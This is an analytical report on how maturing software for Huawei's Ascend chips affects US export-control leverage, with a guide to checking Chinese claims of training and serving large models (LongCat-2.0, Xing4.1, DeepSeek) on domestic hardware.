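# How mature software for Chinese AI chips affects the leverage of US export controls

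## What the export controls restrict and where software comes in

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run large AI models, and of the machinery for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the rules. The government's stated concerns are both commercial and military, including that a Chinese company with enough computing power can build models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

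For most of that time, Chinese companies also faced a software obstacle that was separate from the controls. Nearly all AI software ran on chips from the American firm Nvidia, through CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform. The main Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend line, was hard to program and ran well below its rated speed. That obstacle is now shrinking, and Chinese labs train and serve large models on Chinese chips. Assessing what the controls still achieve requires separating them from the software obstacle, because better Chinese software reduces that obstacle without changing what the controls restrict.

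### From a line of Python to the chip

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). It does many thousands of multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few varied instructions at a time. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best-known kind. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, puts Nvidia at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity, and describes Huawei as the most credible foreign challenger.

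Between a model's code and the chip lies the software stack. Its layers have the same jobs on both sides:

| Layer | Job | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Groups users' requests and runs a finished model on them | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM with an Ascend plug-in, MindIE |
| Framework | Lets developers write a model in Python | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch_npu adapter, or Huawei's own MindSpore |
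| Kernel libraries | Supply ready-made programs for single operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN's operator libraries |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Compiler | Turns newly written kernels into the chip's instructions | CUDA's compiler | CANN's compiler |
| Driver | Hands work to the chip | Nvidia's driver | Ascend driver |

A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation on an accelerator. CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA and is at the same level of the software stack.

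A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices. In PyTorch, a developer writes this operation as `torch.matmul(a, b)`, without naming a chip. PyTorch selects the backend based on where the matrices are stored. If the developer has placed them in an Nvidia GPU's memory (labeled "cuda" in PyTorch), PyTorch passes the call to its CUDA backend. The backend picks a kernel from Nvidia's library to suit the matrices' size and number format. The driver queues the job, the kernel splits the matrices into tiles small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory, and the GPU's arithmetic units process the tiles in parallel.

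The same line of Python works on an Ascend chip, with "npu" as the location. PyTorch's main code doesn't support Ascend, so the call goes through Huawei's torch_npu adapter. According to McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* (May 2025), the adapter plugs into an interface that PyTorch keeps open for outside hardware makers and passes the call to CANN. CANN finds or compiles a kernel for the Ascend chip, and the driver starts it.

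Both routes give the same answer, apart from rounding, but their speeds can differ greatly. If a kernel cuts the tiles badly, the arithmetic units sit idle while data arrives, and the model's necessary calculations use a smaller share of the chip's rated speed. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange results at every step, so a slow or faulty communication library delays all of them.

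### Why CUDA code does not simply run elsewhere

CUDA works only with Nvidia's GPUs. Its compiler produces instructions that Ascend chips cannot execute. Recompiling the source code for Ascend would not be enough to make it run fast, because programmers design fast CUDA kernels around how a GPU groups its arithmetic units and how much fast memory is beside them. Ascend chips have a different internal layout, so a kernel needs a new design to run fast on them.

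Most developers never see this, since they write PyTorch and let the layers underneath handle the rest. Bruegel argues that torch_npu reduces the largest single obstacle to leaving Nvidia for these developers, because they can keep the framework they know. Frontier labs, however, invent model designs for which no library yet has a good kernel, so they write their own. McMahon mentions DeepSeek, one of China's leading labs, as a team adept at working beneath CUDA to get more out of Nvidia's chips. This kind of work is the hardest to move to other chips, so the labs most skilled on Nvidia hardware may have the most to rewrite, though they also have the people best able to do it.

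Rewriting kernels and losing Nvidia's libraries are both switching costs, the expenses a customer bears in moving from one supplier to another. Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, made it free for developers, and has added tuned routines ever since. A team that leaves must replace these with less mature versions, where any exist. Bruegel also counts uncertainty about performance as a switching cost, because a company cannot know how fast its model will run on the new chip until it has done much of the porting.

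Debugging adds to the work of switching to Huawei's chips. McMahon quotes an intern who had spent six months training models on Huawei's Ascend 910B and rarely found answers to errors online. Huawei's engineers had to help with some of the errors. Huawei also sent engineering teams to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help move CUDA training code to CANN. Staff who know Nvidia's tools have to learn new ones. These accounts date from 2024 and early 2025, so they show the kind of extra work a lab faces but are weak evidence of how much there is today. Bruegel wrote in June 2026 that Chinese developers still report serious usability problems, but the article it cites appeared in September 2024.

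A kernel needs to be ported only once, but an adapter that lives outside PyTorch's main code needs ongoing maintenance. It can break when PyTorch changes, because PyTorch's developers do not automatically test their changes against it. A Huawei engineer made this complaint at a PyTorch meeting in Shanghai in 2024.

Serving a finished model is easier to move off Nvidia chips than training one. A trained model is a very large file of numbers plus a description of the operations to perform on them, and neither is specific to Nvidia. According to McMahon, Huawei supports ONNX, an open file format, so that a developer can train a model on Nvidia chips, export it and run it on Ascend. Some operations export badly and need rewriting by hand, but a lab can still stop using CUDA for serving while depending on it for training.

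### What the United States controls as of December 2026

The controls cover five things, the oldest of which is the finished chip. BIS defines the chips it restricts by hardware properties, above all total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Sending such a chip to China requires a licence, and until January 2026 BIS applied a presumption of denial. Under the rule that BIS (2026) issued that month, officials review applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. According to the law firm Covington's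 *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the change applies only to exports from the United States, after independent laboratory testing there, and shipments of the same chips from other countries still face a presumption of denial. A licence also doesn't guarantee supply. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

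High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, has its own entry in the same part of the control list. In 2026 it is the scarcest part in Chinese accelerators. The control limits Chinese chip production because Huawei cannot finish an accelerator without memory, however many processors it has.

Export controls also cover chipmaking equipment, most critically the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these and already faces curbs on selling them to China, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would extend the curbs to an older class of machine, immersion deep ultraviolet, and to its servicing. A servicing ban would affect machines that Chinese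 factories already own, since they need maintenance. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch government opposes the bill, which would force allies to tighten their own controls or face American restrictions on their equipment. The bill was still a proposal on 4 December, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

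The fourth control applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese firm that cannot buy an Nvidia chip might design its own and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make it. To prevent this, BIS presumes that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip, so the foundry needs a licence to ship it unless someone shows that it is not one. The fifth and newest control, on remote access, came in the same rule that tightened the foundry controls.

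### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies could lawfully rent time abroad on chips they could not import. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a lab in Beijing.

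On 19 November 2026 an interim final rule took effect that closes much of this route. BIS (2026) gave the purpose in its press release as stopping companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. The rule is in force now, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it. (Readers of the text will find "Super Intelligence" where they expect "artificial intelligence"; an executive order changed the term.)

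Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must get the licence, not the Chinese tenant. They need one if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s at 15,800 each. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading the chips over several sites that work as one.

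If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese ones, its owner or operator also needs a licence at that point. Centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS decides on applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed, are exempt. This control does not cover HBM on its own.

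BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Johor more or less as before, while a Malaysian-owned competitor there has to apply for a licence.

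The foundry changes apply to the same countries. A chip designer used to have three ways to overcome the presumption that its chip was restricted. It could hold approved or authorised status under the US rules, rely on the foundry's own verification, or have one of 24 approved packaging companies confirm that the chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. Only approved status now remains for a designer that is located, or has its parent company, in a country of concern or any of the five added countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in South Korea's *Electronic Times*). BIS wants to stop a Chinese-funded shell company in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into pieces, each under the transistor limit, and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry.

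Last, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, plus controls on the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and never did, so the rescission changes little in practice, though it removes doubt about which text applies. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two elements: a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the provision that extends US controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

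All the thresholds in these rules apply to hardware. A chip has the same TPP whether its owner gets 20% of its rated speed or 50%, so Huawei can improve CANN without crossing a threshold or needing a licence. The rules do cover software associated with the restricted chips, but that provision limits what American suppliers may export, not what Huawei writes for itself.

### Two kinds of leverage

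People who discuss these controls often use "leverage" for two different things, and software affects each differently. Denial leverage is the effect a control has by leaving the target with less compute. Dependence leverage is the influence a supplier's government has because switching suppliers would be costly for customers.

To see how software affects denial, suppose a lab has 10,000 Ascend chips and trains at a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 20%. Over a year, better kernels raise this to 40%. A training run that used to take 100 days now takes 50, the same effect as adding another 10,000 chips, and no export control could have prevented it. But the lab could hardly double its utilisation again, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and in practice even Nvidia clusters stay far below that. Once the easy gains are gone, the lab needs more chips to get more compute, and the controls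 on chips, memory and equipment constrain it as they did before.

The US also has leverage because Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia would find it hard to switch, and good software for Chinese chips weakens that leverage by making the switch easier. Suppose Washington threatens to end further sales to a Chinese cloud company that has 5,000 Nvidia chips and years of its own CUDA code. If moving to Huawei's Ascend chips would tie up the company's best engineers for a year, the threat hurts, and the company has a reason to press Beijing for a settlement. If the move would take two weeks, the threat loses most of its force, provided that Huawei has chips to sell.

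Denial and dependence also call for opposite policies, since denial means selling less and dependence requires customers to keep buying. Dependence has official support. In the BIS (2026) press release announcing the easier review for the H200, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler stated that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The remote-access rule works against dependence. A Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips in Singapore gets compute, and its engineers also keep writing for CUDA. If it lost access to those chips, the lab would have less compute this year and a stronger reason to make its code work on Ascend. Bruegel similarly argues that the chip controls themselves, together with Beijing's subsidies and procurement preferences, have given Huawei a captive market at home.

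Analysts face three questions. The first is whether the controls lose force as Chinese software matures, which must be answered separately for denial and for dependence. The second is how estimates of China's compute should change, since most of them count chips at their rated speed, but software determines how much of that speed a model can use. The third is whether the United States could control accelerator software as it controls the chips.

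## How to check a claim that a model was trained on Chinese chips

Whether the export controls have weakened depends partly on what Chinese labs can already do without Nvidia chips. Most of the evidence comes from announcements that a lab "trained" a model on Chinese chips. That can mean training a model from scratch on tens of thousands of chips, or fine-tuning another developer's finished model on a few hundred.

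An analyst can work out what such a claim means by asking which stage of training ran on the Chinese chips, which chip the lab used, how many it used and for how long, what utilisation it achieved, what failures occurred, and how good the resulting model was. Labs rarely answer all of these questions.

### The checks in order

The stage comes first because it changes the meaning of every later answer. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). Post-training then refines the model, and inference is running it for users. In June 2026 the South China Morning Post found Chinese chips in wide use for inference but no known case of a top Chinese model pre-trained on them, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

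Pre-training demands a lot of software because all the chips work on one model together, and one faulty chip can hold up thousands. Much of post-training demands less. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each task, a program scores them, and the lab adjusts the model towards the better ones. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) explains that most of the chips' time goes into writing answers. This is the same work as serving users, and separate groups of chips can do it independently. A claim that doesn't specify the training stage may therefore refer only to post-training, such as the refinement of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips that Feng (2026) reported in June in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

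The next thing to check is which chip was used. "Domestic accelerators" run at very different speeds, so nobody outside the lab can calculate utilisation without the chip's name. The name also lets readers check whether the chip was available in time. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, was due only in late 2026, so a model released in spring 2026 cannot have used it. Device counts can also be ambiguous, because Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package and software can treat each die as a device. A count of 10,000 "devices" may therefore mean 10,000 chips or 5,000.

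A chip count means little without the length of the training run, since 50,000 chips running for one month provide the same compute as 10,000 running for five. The claim may also cover only the final run. Labs first test designs and data on smaller models, and Cunningham, an analyst of AI hardware, thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's compute. A lab could therefore do all its experiments on Nvidia chips and still truthfully say that it trained the model on Ascend chips.

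The usual reference point for utilisation on Ascend is Huawei's result for its own model Pangu Ultra, about 30% on roughly 6,000 chips. Huawei's engineers tuned that run, so the figure is a weaker guide to what an ordinary customer would achieve. Many labs report only a relative improvement without the starting figure, so a gain of 50% could mean going from 10% to 15% or from 30% to 45%.

Failures cut the total further. When part of a cluster breaks, the lab restarts from the last saved copy of the model and loses the work done since. Availability is the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes lasting progress. A cluster at 30% utilisation and 50% availability averages 15% of its rated speed over the whole run. Who fixes the faults also matters, because a run that needs Huawei's staff on site is weaker evidence that other companies can use the software.

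A run can also finish but produce a poor model, because small errors in a chip's arithmetic may not stop training. China Telecom's engineers had this problem with a trillion-parameter model on Ascend, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The model had a lower loss (its error in predicting text) than a smaller model in the same family, yet did worse on tests. The engineers traced the worse results to small differences between training and inference calculations, which they had previously tolerated, and removed these differences layer by layer.

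For the three best-documented large runs, the answers look like this:

| Check | TeleChat3-MoE (China Telecom, 2025) | LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, June 2026) | Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | "End-to-end" | "Full training run" | Pre-training; hardware for post-training not stated |
| Chip | Ascend, version not stated | Not stated | Ascend 910C |
| Number | Up to 8,192 | About 50,000, source disputed | 8,192 |
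| Duration | Not stated | "Millions of accelerator-days" | Not stated |
| Utilisation | "High", without a figure | Over 30%, second-hand | "93%", of an unclear baseline |
| Failures | No failure rate | No rollbacks | Availability above 96% |
| Quality | No scores with the training report | Below the frontier | Third on two Chinese leaderboards |

### Working LongCat-2.0 through

LongCat-2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model from Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. Such a model has many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few, so only about 48 billion of LongCat-2.0's 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) are active for a given token. Meituan states in the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that it trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of closely linked AI chips, and that pre-training covered more than 35 trillion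 tokens.

These figures are enough to estimate the work involved. For each token, each active parameter costs about two operations on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameter costs about four more. This gives a standard rule:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For LongCat-2.0, that is 6 × 48 billion active parameters × 35 trillion training tokens, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters by mistake would make the total 33 times too high. The rule leaves out some operations, including those for attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, so the result is accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

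Turning operations into time requires a chip. Cunningham assumes one in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has a rated speed of about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a third of an Nvidia H200's. With the 30% utilisation from Pangu Ultra, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed delivered by one chip: 320 trillion × 30% | 96 trillion operations per second |
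| Work by one chip in a day: × 86,400 seconds | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Accelerator-days if nothing ever stops: 1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 million |
| Accelerator-days at 72% availability | 1.7 million |
| Duration on 50,000 chips | 34 days |

Cunningham's own estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. The two calculations agree if the cluster made progress about 72% of the time, near the top of the 40% to 75% range that Cunningham considers possible. Versions of the 910B differ in speed, and a faster one would allow more downtime. If the cluster made progress only 40% of the time, the same run would need 3 million accelerator-days and take two months. 33 days is therefore a reasonable estimate for a run that went well. Meituan has not disclosed the duration.

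The model card gives pre-training time in millions of accelerator-days, and dividing the total computation by the chip time tests whether that unit is plausible. Two million accelerator-hours would require about 1,400 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, which is more than the rated speed of an H200. Even 9 million hours would require 97% utilisation on a 910B. That total would be possible only on whole 910C packages, and 50,000 of those would have finished in about a week. Two million accelerator-days would require 58 trillion operations per second from each chip, or 18% of a 910B's rated speed with downtime included, so the card's figure is plausible.

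Which chip Meituan used is less certain. The company said that its accelerators had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. Cunningham takes this to rule out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, in the newsletter xyzlabs, reports that other observers think it was the 910C, partly because of a clue that each die had 64 gigabytes. The 910C would fit both memory figures if Meituan counts each of the chip's two dies as an accelerator. In that case, 50,000 accelerators would be only 25,000 finished chips, which would halve an analyst's estimate of how much of Huawei's output the training run took up.

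Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the figure of 50,000 chips to Meituan, but according to xyzlabs, Meituan never officially gave a total and the number comes from Chinese media. Other reports put it at 50,000 to 60,000, or just "ten-thousand-card scale". The model card doesn't name the chip or say how many were used. Until someone produces a statement from Meituan, 50,000 is best treated as a press figure. It affects the estimate of how long training took, but not the estimate of accelerator-days.

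Sources also disagree about efficiency. xyzlabs reports utilisation above 30%, a 1.5-fold improvement in utilisation, and a fall of more than 70% in daily failures, all as Meituan's results. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the two improvements to Huawei and find no disclosed utilisation figure for the run. If utilisation did end near 30% after a 1.5-fold gain, it started near 20%. The failure figure comes without a starting or final count, so it could describe a fall from 100 a day to under 30 or from ten to under three.

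Meituan's more informative claim is that training finished with no rollbacks and no irrecoverable jumps in the loss. A rollback is a return to an older saved copy because the model has gone wrong. Having none over 35 trillion tokens would suggest that the chips' arithmetic was sound. The chips may still have failed often, because restarting from the latest copy after a failure doesn't count as a rollback. The only evidence for the claim is Meituan's own statement.

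### China Telecom's two generations

China Telecom, a state-owned network operator, has published more engineering detail than Meituan. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), its first report on training at this scale, covers models with 105 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 8,192 devices.

Much of the report describes repairs. Ascend chips have a power-saving mode that lowers their clock speed when operations are very short. Mixture-of-experts models have many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during training. A change to the firmware, the software built into the chip, raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 devices. The engineers also reserved processor cores for the training programs, which stopped background tasks from delaying the accelerators and added another 10% to 15% on large clusters. Gains that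 big from two fixes mean that the cluster had been running far below what its hardware allowed. This is good evidence that software was the constraint at the time, but weaker evidence that a customer could have solved the problem alone, since 17 of the report's 54 authors work for Huawei.

Liu and colleagues describe the resulting utilisation as high but give neither a figure for it nor the number of training tokens. Without the token count, readers cannot tell whether the trillion-parameter model was fully trained or only trained long enough to show that the system worked. The question is reasonable because in November 2026, when China Telecom was training a newer trillion-parameter model on Ascend, its engineers still described work at that scale as unexplored territory, with problems that had never appeared in the smaller model.

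The smaller model, Xing4.1-Preview, has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. China Telecom pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, as its engineers report in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Huawei has confirmed the number and identified the system as its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). The training stage, the chip and the number of chips are better documented for this model than for any other large Chinese model discussed here. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the post-training software at length but does not name the chips used, although 量子位 reports that all of the training ran on the 910C.

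China Telecom got part of its training speed by designing Xing4.1 to suit the 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other calculations and at moving data from memory. The engineers chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, which put more of the work into large matrix multiplications and raised training throughput by about 10%. They also changed how the chips share the model so that groups of chips no longer wait for each other to finish their layers, which made each training step 14% faster. An analyst should count these gains separately, because other labs could adopt the sharing software for other models, but a lab with a deep, narrow design gets nothing from Xing4.1's wide layers.

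Utilisation is again the weak point. In a livestream, China Telecom's team said it had raised "training efficiency" from an initial 60% of "equivalent Nvidia compute" to 93%. The 93% is probably relative to what Nvidia chips with the same rated speed would deliver. It cannot sensibly be utilisation in the usual sense, since even Nvidia clusters stay far below that level. If those Nvidia chips reach 40% utilisation, Xing4.1's training reached about 37%.

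The technical report allows a partial check. The engineers timed training steps on 1,024 chips, with each step processing 4.2 million tokens in 16 sequences of 262,144. The fastest step they list took 24.5 seconds. By the six-operations rule, each chip delivered about 17 trillion operations per second, which is 2% of the 910C's rated speed of about 780 trillion, or 4% if the engineers counted single dies. That isn't the utilisation of the whole run, because labs usually do most of pre-training on much shorter sequences. The rule also leaves out attention, which takes up far more of the work when sequences are this long. In the layer that the engineers profiled, three attention-related kernels took 64% of the computing time. Still, the gap between 2% and 93% is so wide that an efficiency figure means little until the lab defines it.

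China Telecom also hasn't said how many tokens it used or how long the run took. If Xing4.1 was trained on as many tokens as LongCat-2.0, it would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of LongCat's total. Its 8,192 chips could do that in three weeks at 30% utilisation or nine weeks at 10%, not counting downtime. Apart from the 93% figure, which is ambiguous, everything China Telecom has published is consistent with either case.

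According to the livestream, availability was above 96%, compared with about 90% when Meta trained a Llama model on more than 16,000 Nvidia chips, and recovery from failures took minutes instead of the previous three hours. The comparison overstates Ascend's advantage, because a cluster with half as many chips should have about half as many failures. Meta's 10% loss would therefore shrink to about 5% on 8,192 chips. If the 96% refers to Xing4.1's cluster and both companies measure the same thing, Ascend's availability is about the same as Nvidia's. That would still be remarkable for hardware with a reputation for instability, but a published failure log is needed to support it.

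### DeepSeek, and the runs still to come

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips after encouragement from the Chinese authorities. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and some blamed unstable chips, slow links between chips, and inferior software. DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at low-level programming, so their failure is strong evidence about the state of Ascend training in the first half of 2025. But China Telecom describes later repairs, so the failure is poor evidence about late 2026.

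DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026, and people still disagree about how it trained the model. DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Ascend. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Huawei's statement did not specify which stage. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that this many chips could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that none of this establishes pre-training on Huawei hardware.

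Arithmetic can't establish whether DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. The larger version of V4 has about 49 billion active parameters, almost the same as LongCat-2.0. If DeepSeek also used 35 trillion tokens, 16,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilisation could have pre-trained it in about 32 days, or about six weeks at 75% availability. The fleet was therefore large enough on paper, if DeepSeek had it in time. The evidence that DeepSeek used other hardware is circumstantial. Cunningham has the impression that DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs. A November report in STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet, also said that Ascend chips were mainly used for inference for DeepSeek's models. Analysts should record V4's pre-training hardware as unknown, and count the model neither as a success for Ascend nor as proof that DeepSeek still needs Nvidia.

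The same report is the source for DeepSeek's plan to train its next model, V5, on Ascend. It cites several unnamed people in the industry, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A plan cannot pass any of the checks yet. Training V5 on Ascend would be an important test because DeepSeek would be retrying what it failed to do in 2025. If V5 appears, the first thing to check is whether it was pre-trained on Ascend.

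Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). A named executive on an earnings call has more to lose from a false statement than an anonymous source does. But Wu didn't specify the training stage or the number of chips, judging by the account in 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026). He did give a product schedule, with T-Head's M890 chip on the market in 2026 and successors in 2027 and 2028. If the run proves to be large-scale pre-training, it would show that a second Chinese software stack can do this work, which would weaken the assumption that China depends on Huawei's.

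### How good the resulting models are

Meituan's model card compares LongCat-2.0 with leading American models from around the time of its release. These are four of the ten tests, all scored in per cent:

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 78.9 |
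| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 |

On these numbers, LongCat-2.0 roughly matches two of its three American rivals at programming, but it is about ten points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on software engineering and trails all three in research and science. Meituan tested LongCat itself but took the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, except Claude's on GPQA-diamond, so the test conditions may differ. Third-party benchmarks place LongCat-2.0 lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightweight models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Before its release, LongCat-2.0 appeared anonymously on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and reportedly ranked third in the world by monthly use.

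Xing4.1-Preview ranked third for both agent tasks and coding in the November 2026 rankings from SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation group. Its agent score was 96.2 (云, 2026, *国芯训国模，真交卷了*), tied with one other model and just behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, light versions of Chinese model families, which both scored 96.6. Several models scored above 96, so the test is too easy to separate them. The coding score of 73.3 is more informative because it is ten points above the next model, an earlier DeepSeek Flash. Neither score shows how Xing4.1 compares with the strongest American models of that month.

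A lower score doesn't by itself show that the chips are worse, because data, training methods and the amount of compute all affect quality. LongCat-2.0 would presumably have scored much the same if Meituan had run the same calculations on Nvidia hardware. Slower chips limit how many experiments a lab can run and how large a final run it can complete in a given time. Quality is therefore most useful as a check that the calculations were correct. Both models are good enough to rule out the kind of hidden numerical fault that China Telecom found in its trillion-parameter run, at least in any severe form.

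### Feasible, at an unknown cost

Since the R2 failure, two companies, apparently working independently, have reported pre-training large, competent models on Chinese chips. Anyone can download and test both models, but that can't show which chips trained them. The evidence for the chips is still the companies' word and, for Xing4.1, Huawei's too. But LongCat's figures are consistent with one another, and China Telecom has described its methods in more detail than an invented run would need. This evidence is strong enough to accept that pre-training on the scale of 10²⁵ operations is feasible on Chinese hardware. For larger runs there are only estimates, such as Cunningham's for a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

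How many chips the run needed, and for how long, is much less certain. At 30% utilisation and across Cunningham's range for availability, LongCat's chips delivered between 12% and 23% of their rated speed over the run. At the lower end, Meituan needed nearly twice as many chips, or nearly twice as much time, as at the upper end. A lab could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of training tokens, the accelerator-days including downtime, and the exact version of the chip. Meituan has published the token count and, loosely, the accelerator-days, while China Telecom has published only the chip version. It is still not publicly known whether Chinese chips can also produce a frontier model, because neither LongCat-2.0 nor Xing4.1 has been shown to be one and DeepSeek has not said how it pre-trained V4.

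## How to check a claim that Chinese chips serve models efficiently

Chinese labs use domestic chips much more widely for serving models than for pre-training them. Claims about serving are also easier to check, because outsiders can time a running service and DeepSeek has published much of the code it uses on Ascend. But "efficient" has several meanings. A chip that serves one user very quickly may be expensive to use for thousands, and a company can publish whichever figure looks better.

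### Why serving is easier to move than training

A lab serves a finished model by running many separate copies of it, so its chips don't all depend on one another as they do in pre-training. If each copy takes 128 cards, a fleet of 16,000 cards holds 125 copies, and one broken card stops less than 1% of the fleet.

The chips within one copy still depend on each other. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token must go to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, infer from DeepSeek's figures that simple code for the expert layers of its V4 Flash model would spend nearly half its time on this traffic. Serving therefore needs good communication software too, but for about a hundred chips instead of tens of thousands.

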